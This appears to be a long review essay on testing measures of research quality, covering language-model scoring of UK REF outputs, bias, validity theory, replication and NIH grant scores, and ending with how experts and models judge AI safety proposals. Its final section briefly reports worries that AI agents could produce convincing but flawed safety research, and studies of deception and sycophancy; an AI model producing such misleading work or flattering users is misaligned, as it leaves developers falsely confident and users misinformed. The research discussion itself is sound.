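*Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* summarises a much less encouraging earlier result, in which Wu and colleagues (2025) had three models sort 15,000 biomedical articles into three quality classes. The highest kappa was 0.059, barely better than chance. But kappa counts exact matches, so a model that puts nearly every article in one class scores badly even if its ranking contains some information about quality.

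### A direct comparison with colleagues' reviews

University departments often review their own staff's work before deciding what to submit to the REF. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) uses such reviews of 58 articles from the information school at the University of Sheffield. Two colleagues had read each article, and senior staff had agreed on a rating. ChatGPT 4o, ChatGPT 4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored each article 30 times, using either the title and abstract or versions of the full text.

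All the correlations with the departmental ratings were positive, and all but one were statistically significant. Langfeldt and colleagues describe them as moderate. With only 58 articles, they could not establish which model or input was best. When Gemini was given the complete PDFs, 95% of its 1,740 scores were 3s.

Access to the full text gave the models no consistent advantage, and Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the scores are guesses rather than evaluations. The models also criticised articles for omitting details that were in the full text but not in the abstract. This evidence supports the conclusion for rigour, which nobody can check from an abstract. The support is weaker for significance, because a specialist might also learn much of what matters from an abstract.

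The written reports differed more than the scores. Colleagues mentioned specific problems and drew on their knowledge of the field. The models' reports were repetitive and long, up to 800 words on a 180-word abstract. They used phrases from the guidelines, such as "internationally excellent", without much justification. In one case the human reviewer thought the results would be useful only where the study took place, while the models praised the importance of the topic. Authors rarely admit that their work has little value elsewhere, so a model that relies on the authors' account will tend to miss this kind of weakness.

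### Research environments

The REF also grades the conditions in which researchers work, partly from a statement that each department writes. These grades made up 15% of the overall result in 2021. The REF publishes them for each department, so researchers can use the actual grades instead of a proxy. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini score 1,872 statements. The rank correlation between its scores and the panels' grades was above 0.6 in 27 of the 34 units, and the highest was 0.79, in sociology.

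Clinical medicine was an exception, with a weak and statistically insignificant correlation of 0.30. ChatGPT gave 23 of the 31 departments the top score, while the panel gave it to four. The later ChatGPT 5.1 did no better in this field. In communication and media studies, however, ChatGPT 5 reached a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for 4o-mini, so results from older models may understate what newer ones can do.

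The high correlations don't necessarily mean that the models can identify good research environments. When ChatGPT 5 gave a communication and media department 3.5 or less, its report always mentioned funding as a weakness. Research income also predicted the human panels' grades in most subjects in REF 2014, according to a study by Pinar and Unlu that Kousha and colleagues cite. A simple formula based on income might therefore reproduce some of the models' agreement with expert scores. Comparing the models with such a formula would show how much the rest of the statement improves their predictions.

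### Style, topic and reputation

If a model's scores depend on features unrelated to quality, authors can exploit them. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, measured the complexity of the abstracts of 99,277 REF articles using the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which rises with words per sentence and syllables per word. The table compares how strongly complexity correlated with the average score from three ChatGPT models and with Thelwall's own scores, for samples of 500 articles in each of six fields.

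| Field | Correlation with ChatGPT's scores | Correlation with Thelwall's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, food and veterinary science | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Clinical medicine | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Allied health | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Public health | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Biology | 0.06 | 0.02 |

More complex abstracts had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 units, but came from departments with significantly higher REF averages in only nine. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because using department averages weakens every correlation with the human scores. In engineering, the correlations were 0.215 for ChatGPT and 0.073 for the department averages. If a tenth of the variation in REF scores lay between departments, 0.073 would correspond to about 0.23 for single articles, and the difference would disappear. The table avoids this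 problem but relies on one person's scores.

Kousha and Thelwall didn't test whether complex writing causes higher scores. Someone could test this by rewriting abstracts in simpler or more complex language, without changing their content, and having the model score each version. If complex writing does raise scores, researchers could improve theirs by making their abstracts harder to read.

Language models' scores also vary with an article's topic and methods. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. With the OpenAI model, the word "viruses" appeared in 4.0% of the higher-scoring half of articles and 0.9% of the lower-scoring half, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% and 5.3%. Research on genes and cells tended to score high, and research on patients and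 students low. Many of these patterns also appeared within single journals, so differences between journals can't fully explain them.

Without human scores for these articles, nobody can tell which patterns reflect real differences in quality. But the two models' scores also differed systematically, so at least one of the models is biased. Gemma gave relatively high scores to articles on machine learning, and the OpenAI model to articles on viruses and those whose abstracts mentioned China.

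Thelwall also summarises an earlier analysis by Thelwall and Kurt, which found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to highly cited articles, articles in high-impact journals and articles by authors from large Western countries. Each association could reflect quality, since rich countries spend more on research and other scientists may cite better work more often. It could also come from reputation, or from writing habits common in those countries and journals.

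A model might also have seen the REF results during training. This seems unlikely for articles, because linking an article to its department's average requires matching two public spreadsheets. Kousha and Thelwall report that, in earlier tests, ChatGPT could rarely identify an article's department, or even its journal, from the title and abstract. The risk is greater for environment statements, which usually identify the university that wrote them. Kousha and colleagues think a model might connect a statement with the university's press releases celebrating its grade, or with the university's reputation.

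Language models may give higher scores to more predictable text, according to research that Thelwall cites, and this could favour newer articles written with a model's help. Tests on REF 2021 articles can't show whether this happens, because those articles appeared between 2014 and 2020, before researchers were using ChatGPT to write.

### When copying the panel's bias looks like accuracy

All these researchers count a model as better if it agrees more closely with human scores. That can reward a model for copying the humans' mistakes. Suppose a panel's score is the sum of an article's quality (with variance 1), a bias towards a prestigious style (variance 0.5) and random error (variance 0.5), all unrelated to each other. One model measures quality perfectly and another measures quality plus the same bias:

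| | Correlation with the panel's scores | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Model that measures quality | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Model that also copies the bias | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Anyone who chose between them by agreement with the panel would pick the worse model.

The 2022 programs were directly exposed to this problem because they learned from panel scores. In some units, articles with qualitative methods received disproportionately low scores, and Thelwall and colleagues thought the programs might use this pattern to make predictions. If the panels had undervalued such research, the programs would have learned to undervalue it too, and this would have raised their accuracy as it is usually measured, by agreement with panel scores.

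The language models did not need REF scores for training, but researchers chose prompts and procedures partly by how well the results matched REF scores. For environment statements, Kousha and colleagues told ChatGPT to act as a "very strict academic expert" because this had produced higher correlations in earlier experiments. They also suggest that agreement between the panels and ChatGPT tends to validate both, if the two are independent. They may not be independent. Pinar and Unlu found that members of the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities, tended to receive higher environment grades even after allowing for income and size, and a model may have learned these universities' reputations from its training text.

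### What universities and panels may do

In 2025, REF-AI, a study led by Richard Watermeyer of the University of Bristol, found that some universities were already creating generative AI tools for the REF. In HEPI's *Pause for REFlection*, the researchers describe a broad consensus that the REF will rely more on AI and might have to become fully automated to survive. Participants suggested using AI to find evidence, write narratives and score outputs, though some strongly warned against it.

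One proposed safeguard is for human experts to confirm every final judgment. Wonkhe's *Before we automate REF there are three issues* objects that people who mostly check a machine's scores may gradually lose the expertise to correct them. A tired assessor with hundreds of articles to review might also accept most of the machine's suggestions, and the check would then add little.

The final guidance for REF 2029 forbids panellists to upload submitted material to an AI tool or to use AI to generate judgments of quality (Salmon, 2026, *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*). Watermeyer and James Wilsdon, who chaired the *Metric Tide* review, expect the ban to become harder to sustain. Even with the ban, models could still influence the assessment if universities use them to decide which articles to submit.

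Meanwhile, the government is funding research on alternatives. Its Metascience Unit, which studies how science works and how to fund it, wants to develop separate indicators of qualities such as novelty, rigour and impact and validate each for a particular task. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) quotes the unit's co-head, Ben Steyn, as arguing that simply giving a paper to a language model "risks abdicating responsibility and accountability". He wants people to keep making the value judgments and describes the programme as exploratory, with no commitment to use the indicators.

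Separate indicators would make it easier to see why an article scored well. Somebody would still have to decide how to weight them, and the unit is funding philosophers of science to study who should decide. The UK government says the unit is also running a global competition for AI-driven measures of novelty. Science Business' *UK Research and Innovation will run idea workshops and fund 12-month projects* describes a £3 million fund for new indicators that assessment exercises could use. UKRI's *Metascience Research Grants Successful Projects* (2025) includes a grant to Thelwall to test language models on REF and journal reviews. Thelwall is an author of every study of language-model scoring described in detail here, so replication by other teams would be particularly useful.

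The exercise after 2029 could look quite different. At a Universities UK conference in December 2026, Elizabeth Gadd, who co-wrote the environment study, suggested paring back the REF and using it mainly to learn about the health of research in universities. Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the bodies that run the exercise, was more cautious. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reports her view that too much money is at stake for experiments. Firth said the funders would not adopt a radically different method until they had tested it and, Salmon adds, until it was widely seen as robust. She thought acceptance might be a bigger obstacle than the models' ability, which is improving quickly.

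A proper test would need the panels' scores for individual articles, so the REF team would have to give researchers access to the 2029 scores before deleting them. It would also need some articles that independent experts had scored without seeing the journal, the authors or the university. Otherwise, a model could pass by copying the panels' biases.

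## How can a quality measure be tested when true quality cannot be observed?

When scores from a citation indicator or a language model correlate with a panel's scores, both may reflect the quality of the research or the fame of its authors. The correlation alone can't show which. Psychologists had the same problem in the 1950s, when they had many tests of traits such as anxiety but no way to observe the traits themselves.

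### Measures without a gold standard

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to validate a test when no criterion is good enough to check it against. In one of their examples, four tests of "compulsive rigidity" and a psychiatrist's rating of the same patients are all positively correlated. The rating is not necessarily more accurate than the tests, because the psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid for straightening a desk blotter, which is no better evidence than a test result. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that the correlations show only that all five measures "assess some common factor". In most of the British studies, the panel's judgment is in the same position as the psychiatrist's rating.

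Cronbach and Meehl used the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the intended trait, and they proposed checking it with a whole set of predictions instead of one correlation. For example, a theory of anxiety implies that scores on a valid anxiety test should correlate with how tense a student's friends think the student is, but not with social class, and that some experiments should change the scores. A valid score for research quality should fall if someone adds an error to the paper, stay the same if someone changes the author's name, and help predict whether the result will replicate.

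A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. People accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why they worked. A language model could likewise become more trustworthy than panels, but agreeing with them would only be the first step.

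Cronbach and Meehl also wanted to know how valid a test is. If "creativity" means something independent of knowledge, and a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with a problem-solving task that requires creativity, they tentatively put the relevant part at 36% or more. A university's fame may not be irrelevant in the way arithmetic knowledge is, because famous universities may also do better research. A correlation between fame and a panel's scores therefore doesn't show how much of the variation in those scores is irrelevant.

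### Several qualities, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every score reflects both a trait and the method of measuring it. In data they reprinted from a study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates' ratings seem to have reflected a general opinion of each child, which psychologists call a halo effect.

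Campbell and Fiske proposed detecting this by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. The table shows invented figures for an expert panel and a language model that each score papers for rigour and significance.

| | Panel, rigour | Panel, significance | Model, rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, significance | 0.70 | | |
| Model, rigour | 0.35 | 0.33 | |
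| Model, significance | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

Campbell and Fiske had four requirements:

1. Two methods should agree about the same trait. The correlations of 0.35 for rigour and 0.36 for significance meet this requirement.
2. They should agree more about the same trait than about different traits. Here they barely do, since the correlations across traits are 0.33 and 0.34.
3. Agreement about one trait across methods should be higher than the correlation between different traits within one method. The figures fail badly, with 0.35 and 0.36 against 0.70 and 0.80.
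4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method is used. Checking this requires at least three traits.

The full table suggests that the panel's and the model's scores both reflect a general impression of each paper and hardly distinguish rigour from significance, so the 0.35 alone would misleadingly suggest moderate agreement about rigour. That impression could still be accurate, if rigorous papers also tend to be significant, or it could come from the journal's name.

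The REF can't supply such a table because it gives each output a single score. Italy's latest assessment could, because each reviewer scored originality, methodology and impact separately before discussing the paper with the other reviewer. If ANVUR released those scores, researchers could treat the two reviewers as two methods. The test would be weak, though, because two academics reading the same article are much alike, and Campbell and Fiske describe agreement between very similar methods as reliability and agreement between very different methods as validity.

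### Three measures of one hidden quality

With two measures, a correlation of 0.3 could come from a good panel and poor citation data, or the reverse. A third measure makes it possible to estimate how good each one is, under a strong assumption. Suppose that a panel, a citation indicator and a language model score the same papers, and rescale all the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

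panel = aQ + e₁

citations = bQ + e₂

model = cQ + e₃

Q is the latent quality of a paper, also with a variance of 1, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are errors. The numbers a, b and c are each measure's correlation with quality, or its validity. If the errors are unrelated to quality and to each other, the measures correlate only because each reflects Q:

r(panel, citations) = ab

r(panel, model) = ac

r(citations, model) = bc

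Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only a:

a² = r(panel, citations) × r(panel, model) / r(citations, model)

Suppose the panel's scores correlate at 0.3 with citations and 0.4 with the model's scores, and citations correlate at 0.3 with the model's scores. We can calculate each measure's validity from these correlations without observing quality. The panel's squared validity is 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.40, so quality accounts for 40% of the variation in its scores. The squared validity is 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.225 for citations and 0.40 for the model. Taking square roots gives validities of 0.63 for the panel and the model and 0.47 for citations.

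Small changes in the correlations can change the estimates a lot. If the correlation between citations and the model were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the panel's squared validity would rise from 0.40 to 0.60. If it were 0.1, the result would be an impossible 1.2, which would mean that the assumptions were wrong or the sample was too small. But a possible result doesn't confirm the assumptions, because some set of three validities will usually fit the three correlations exactly. A fourth measure allows a partial check. If the assumptions hold, r(panel, citations) × r(model, fourth) should equal r(panel, model) × r(citations, fourth), since both are the product of all four validities.

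A prestige cue that influences two of the measures makes their errors correlate. Suppose all three measures have a validity of 0.5, so that quality gives each pair a correlation of 0.25. If the panel and the model are also both biased towards famous universities, their correlation might be 0.40. The formula then gives a squared validity of 0.40 for both the panel and the model, but only 0.16 for citations, because they don't share the bias. The true value is 0.25 for all three.

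If prestige influences all three measures, the problem may be impossible to detect. Suppose their common factor is half quality and half prestige, with the two unrelated. The correlations could still be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the formula would still give 0.40 for the panel, but quality would account for only 20% of the variation in the panel's scores. If the common factor were entirely prestige, quality would account for none of the variation, and the correlations would be the same. A fourth measure with the same mixture of quality and prestige would also pass the check.

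The formula can also underrate a measure. If only the panel notices a subtle flaw in a proof, its lower score for that paper won't match the other measures, and the formula counts the difference as error in the panel's score. The formula estimates how well each measure tracks what all three share, which may include things other than quality and leave out parts of it.

To test a quality measure, researchers need evidence that a paper's fame can't influence. They can create it themselves or get it by repeating the study. Adding more measures that fame can influence won't solve the problem.

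### Planting errors

If researchers put a mistake into a manuscript, they know it is there and can see who finds it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) did this in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, a trial of training for 607 reviewers at the medical journal BMJ. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article on peer review, reports that the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into articles already accepted for publication. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each of three articles and found on average 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%.

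If all errors were equally hard to find and reviewers worked independently, three reviewers together would find about 66% of them. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes and miss the same subtle ones. The averages may also understate what reviewers can see, since someone who has found three fatal flaws has little reason to list a fourth. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and found that training may slightly improve error detection.

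An experimenter would also need to send some reviewers a version without the planted errors, to see whether they object to things that aren't wrong. A reviewer who criticised everything would find every planted error but would be no help in choosing between papers.

The test measures whether reviewers can recognise a lack of rigour. It does not measure whether they can judge significance, because an article on an unimportant question can be free of errors. The test also works for language models if they read the full paper. It cannot be used for citations, because nobody should publish flawed articles to see who cites them.

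### Replication

Repeating a study with new data gives a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the original paper. The US defence research agency DARPA funded a large programme of this kind, SCORE, which sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). SCORE's researchers tried to replicate 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49% of these papers replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

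Replication is an imperfect criterion too. The researchers tried 13 definitions of success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75%. A replication can also fail by chance, or because it differed from the original study in an important way.

Even an imperfect outcome can show which of two measures is better. Let a, b and d be the correlations of panel scores, citations and replication with the quality that the researchers want to measure. If the errors in replication are unrelated to those in panel scores and citations, the correlation with replication will be ad for panel scores and bd for citations. The ratio of the two is a/b, which doesn't depend on d. So if panel scores had a correlation of 0.3 with replication and citations had one of 0.1, the panel's validity would be three times that of citations, however noisy replication is. This applies only to the part of quality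 that replication reflects. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022), a study of 45,144 articles in the behavioural and brain sciences, gives some reason to expect citations to do badly on such tests.

Two SCORE teams asked people to predict whether claims would replicate. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, where participants traded assets whose value depended on the outcome and the price served as a forecast. repliCATS had groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compared the forecasts with the results of 37 replications. In both projects, a claim that replicated had a higher forecast than one that didn't about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the teams turned forecasts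 into yes-or-no predictions, the markets were right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. With only 37 replications, each figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

Other results are less encouraging. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, which combined evidence from across SCORE, found a median correlation of 0.23 between replicability and predictions of it, ranging from −0.10 to 0.47. That median includes machine predictions. If we assume a bell curve, the 76% for human forecasts corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, near the top of the range. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.43 for market prices but only 0.26 for survey answers, which is statistically compatible with zero.

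Experts therefore seem to have some ability to recognise results that won't hold up, which is one aspect of rigour. But these forecasters answered one specific question about one claim, while a REF assessor gives a whole article a single score for three criteria. The forecasts therefore don't show that REF scores reflect this ability.

Replication is a particularly useful test for machines, because a program can't pass it just by copying a panel's biases. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated systems in SCORE failed to tell replicable claims from the rest. Programs in a public competition that began in 2025 did better. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the typical program's chance of ranking a replicable claim above a non-replicable one rose from 53% in the first round to 66% in the second.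 In the third round, 61% of the claims with the highest forecasts replicated, compared with 29% of those with the lowest (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*). That round had only 41 claims. The 61% and 29% also come from each team's best program, selected after the outcomes were known, so they probably make the programs look somewhat more accurate than they are.

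SCORE's results also suggest that rigour may not be a single quantity. Besides replicating studies, its researchers repeated the original analyses with the original data and tried other reasonable analyses of the same data. The pairwise correlations between success on these three tests were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, though the way the team selected claims probably distorted one of them. The three-measure formula assumes that all the measures reflect one hidden quality, so it would give misleading results if they reflected several unrelated ones.

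### Changing the name on the paper

An experimenter can also keep the paper the same and change what reviewers know about it. The WSDM conference, for example, showed authors' names to only some reviewers, and those reviewers favoured famous authors and institutions.

Cronbach and Meehl describe how such experiments can put an upper limit on a test's validity. One of their examples is a questionnaire whose scores change when people try to impress an employer instead of telling the truth. The limit may still be high. Suppose 20% of papers have famous authors, and showing the names raises those papers' scores by half a standard deviation. The names then account for 0.5² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4% of the variation in scores. This effect would be seriously unfair to unknown authors near the cut-off, but up to 96% of the variation could still come from quality.

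Reviewers may also have good reasons to consider names. Someone who can't check a laboratory's raw data might reasonably trust the laboratory if it has a good record. Researchers could test whether names make reviewers more or less accurate by comparing how well scores given with and without names predict replication.

A researcher could cheaply run this kind of test on thousands of articles with a language model, changing only the journal or university. Such experiments show whether a score depends on something it perhaps shouldn't, but they don't directly measure rigour, originality or significance.

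### Waiting for later outcomes

Significance depends largely on what happens after publication, so the obvious test is to compare a measure's scores with later outcomes. The largest study of this kind followed more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Expert committees had given each application a percentile score, with lower scores for better applications. The study compared grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year, adjusting for the applicants' publications, experience and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse, about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents.

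Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds worse ones. Among these, the percentile accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant with above-median citations had only a 54% chance of having a better score than one with below-median citations. Of the grants with the best possible percentile, zero, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and let a lottery choose among them.

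Both analyses can be right. Fang and colleagues also found that each additional percentile point was associated with about 10 fewer citations on average. A 10-point difference therefore corresponds to nearly 100 fewer citations, a large gap when the median grant had about 128. But citations vary so much between grants that a clear difference in averages is little help in predicting any one grant's citations. Fang and colleagues also couldn't adjust for the year of the award, so some of the variation that scores didn't predict came from comparing old grants with new ones.

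Lindner and Nakamura (2015), who both worked for the NIH, argued in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that data on funded grants can't properly test peer review. In 2007 and 2008, the NIH funded only 17% of new applications, and 97% of those it funded were in the top 30%. Excluding the weak cases can hide much of a test's value. In an example they cite, scores on a screening test for pilots correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

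Correcting for this strengthens the correlation between NIH scores and citations, but it remains weak. Fang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 in the top fifth of applications. If scores follow a bell curve and the relationship is the same across the whole range, the correlation among all applications would be about 0.19. The correction matters little for their main argument, because the NIH mostly chooses between applications near the top.

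Another problem is that the NIH often changed projects after review, for example by cutting their budgets or asking applicants to fix weaknesses, so the score was for a different project from the one that produced the results. Lindner and Nakamura say a proper test would require funding projects at random from the whole range of scores.

Citations would still be a poor outcome to test against. A test of whether peer review measures quality better than citations do can't use citations as the measure of quality, because citations would match it perfectly by definition. Using citations this way also makes panels look accurate when they share the same biases. For example, reviewers may score a proposal highly because its topic is fashionable, and other researchers may cite the resulting papers for the same reason. Controlling for an applicant's past record removes some of the influence of fame,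 but not the influence of fashion. Lindner and Nakamura add that authors often cite work because it supports their argument, and that striking positive results receive more citations than equally relevant negative ones.

Patents are a somewhat more independent outcome, because the people who file them have different motives from those who write academic papers. But many valuable studies have no commercial use. For medical research, changes in treatment or in patients' health would be better outcomes to measure, but they are much harder to trace to one grant.

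Rigour is easier to test than significance because an experimenter can add a known error to a manuscript but not a known amount of significance. Originality is in between, since a reader can check whether an idea had appeared before, but not as easily whether it was an important advance. Significance also depends on what would have happened without the research. If another laboratory was about to publish the same discovery a month later, the first paper may have made little difference even if it receives thousands of citations. If a study leads doctors to stop prescribing a harmful drug, its main benefit is the illness it prevents. Researchers can estimate that benefit only by comparison, for example between hospitals that stopped using the drug early and similar ones that stopped later.

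## How well do experts, models and citations judge AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to understand, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems. Some of it deals with failures that people can already observe, such as chatbots agreeing with whatever a user believes. Much of the rest concerns systems that don't exist yet. For example, research on "scalable oversight" looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

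Researchers can compare hospitals that stop using a harmful drug early with those that stop late, but a global catastrophe caused by AI would allow no such comparison. Suppose a line of research may have halved the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and no catastrophe happens. The chance of that outcome was 95% if the research worked and 90% if it didn't, so someone who began with even odds should now be only 51% confident that it worked. If several groups had worked on the problem, nobody could tell from the outcome which of them deserved the credit.

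Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that AI agents could produce convincing safety research with critical errors that neither people nor the agents notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe.

There is little direct evidence on how well anyone judges AI safety research. The two most relevant studies, both co-written by staff of the AI company Anthropic, use very different standards. One relies on expert opinion about projects that exist only as proposals, while the other measures results, but only for failures that already have tests.

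### Building a test from expert opinion

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well language models can tell which of two safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write thousands of short proposals and kept 135, three for each of 45 research questions. They chose these partly for their similarity to proposals by human researchers.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them read each proposal and scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and stated their confidence. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair, excluding ties.

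| Preferences | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 70 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 58 | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 18 | 83% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Independent conference reviewers agreed more often, 61% of the time, but they judged a wider range of work. One model had written all the safety proposals, and the selection had already removed many of the weaker ones.

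Baig and colleagues attribute the rise in agreement from 53% to 68% to discussion combined with the confidence filter. The evidence that discussion helped is weak. It didn't raise agreement across all preferences, and the rise from 59% to 68% among confident researchers is small enough to be due to chance. Discussion also hardly made NeurIPS committees more consistent.

The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, as a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* pointed out. More time might have prevented some of the disagreements. In a sample of 129 disagreements, 17% arose mainly because someone had misread the proposal, 9% because someone didn't know of earlier work, and 6% because the text was confusing. But more careful reading would not resolve the 23% that came from different expectations, for example about how future AI systems will behave, or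 the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

### Where the 77% comes from

For the final test, Baig and colleagues used only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference became the correct answer, or label. To get enough pairs, they also compared proposals written for different questions. They then limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

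Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. For each proposal, they took a score from someone who had not discussed it with the researcher behind the label. They then checked whether the proposal labelled as better had the higher score, and it did in 77% of the 85 pairs that didn't end in a tie.

The 77% is therefore an estimate of how often experts agree with another expert on pairs that the other expert found easy. Baig and colleagues think it is slightly too low, because some researchers give higher scores than others. It may also be too high, because they measured the effect of their filters on the same judgments. Four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, and without those pairs the figure falls to about 70%. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so the test depends heavily on their tastes.

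### How the models did

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the researchers' scoring instructions and asked them to predict the labels. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The average was 52%, and the lowest was 41%.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. If 19 people answered the 92 questions by flipping coins, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one did as well as Fable 5. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more computing time to reason, which would be surprising if it were only guessing, but most other models showed no such improvement. Small changes to the question also affected scores. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, matched 51% of the labels when asked to predict a researcher's choice and 62% when asked for its own opinion.

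The gap between models and experts is also uncertain. On the 52 pairs without the four repeated proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers scored about 70%. With so few pairs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The models made some errors because they often chose a proposal for how well it answered the question that had prompted it, which they had been instructed to ignore. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

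Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, matched 56% of the labels, and Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored lower. So far, language models have done worse at judging safety proposals than journal articles, where their scores correlated with expert scores in most fields.

### What an expert label can certify

If one proposal in each pair really is better, agreement between researchers can suggest how often they recognise it. Suppose two researchers each choose the better proposal with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

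agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 77% then gives p = 0.87, so the labels would be wrong 13% of the time, and even a perfect judge would match only 87% of them.

But the researchers' mistakes may not be independent. Suppose each picks the more fashionable proposal 87% of the time, and fashion is unrelated to value. They would still agree 77% of the time but choose the better proposal only half the time. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they probably share some tastes.

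Baig and colleagues' data offer some evidence of what those tastes were. They asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more feasible and more important for safety. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models picked as more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less feasible (−0.29 to −0.42). Their preferences correlated only weakly with the models' judgments of importance (0.07 to 0.23), though those judgments closely matched the models' own choices. Either the models are poor judges of importance or the researchers gave it too little weight. We can't tell which from the labels, because they come from the same researchers.

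A label can therefore show that an experienced researcher confidently preferred one proposal for a four-month project and that colleagues would probably agree, but not that the project would work or that its success would make AI safer. Carrying out the projects would show only whether they work.

The labels also provide little evidence about choosing among excellent proposals, which funders often have to do. Only 8 of the 50 proposals in the test received a 4 or 5 from the researcher who labeled them. All 50 were for short experimental projects, so the results may not apply to theoretical work or AI policy research.

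### Scoring ideas by their results

For some safety problems, researchers can test an idea instead of asking experts about it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten such problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each problem had several benchmarks (standard tests of a model's behaviour). AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain small models, tried them and used the scores to improve their next attempts.

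For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the shares multiplied together. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap would score 22%, although the simple average is 35%. A method that closed none of the gap on just one benchmark would score zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

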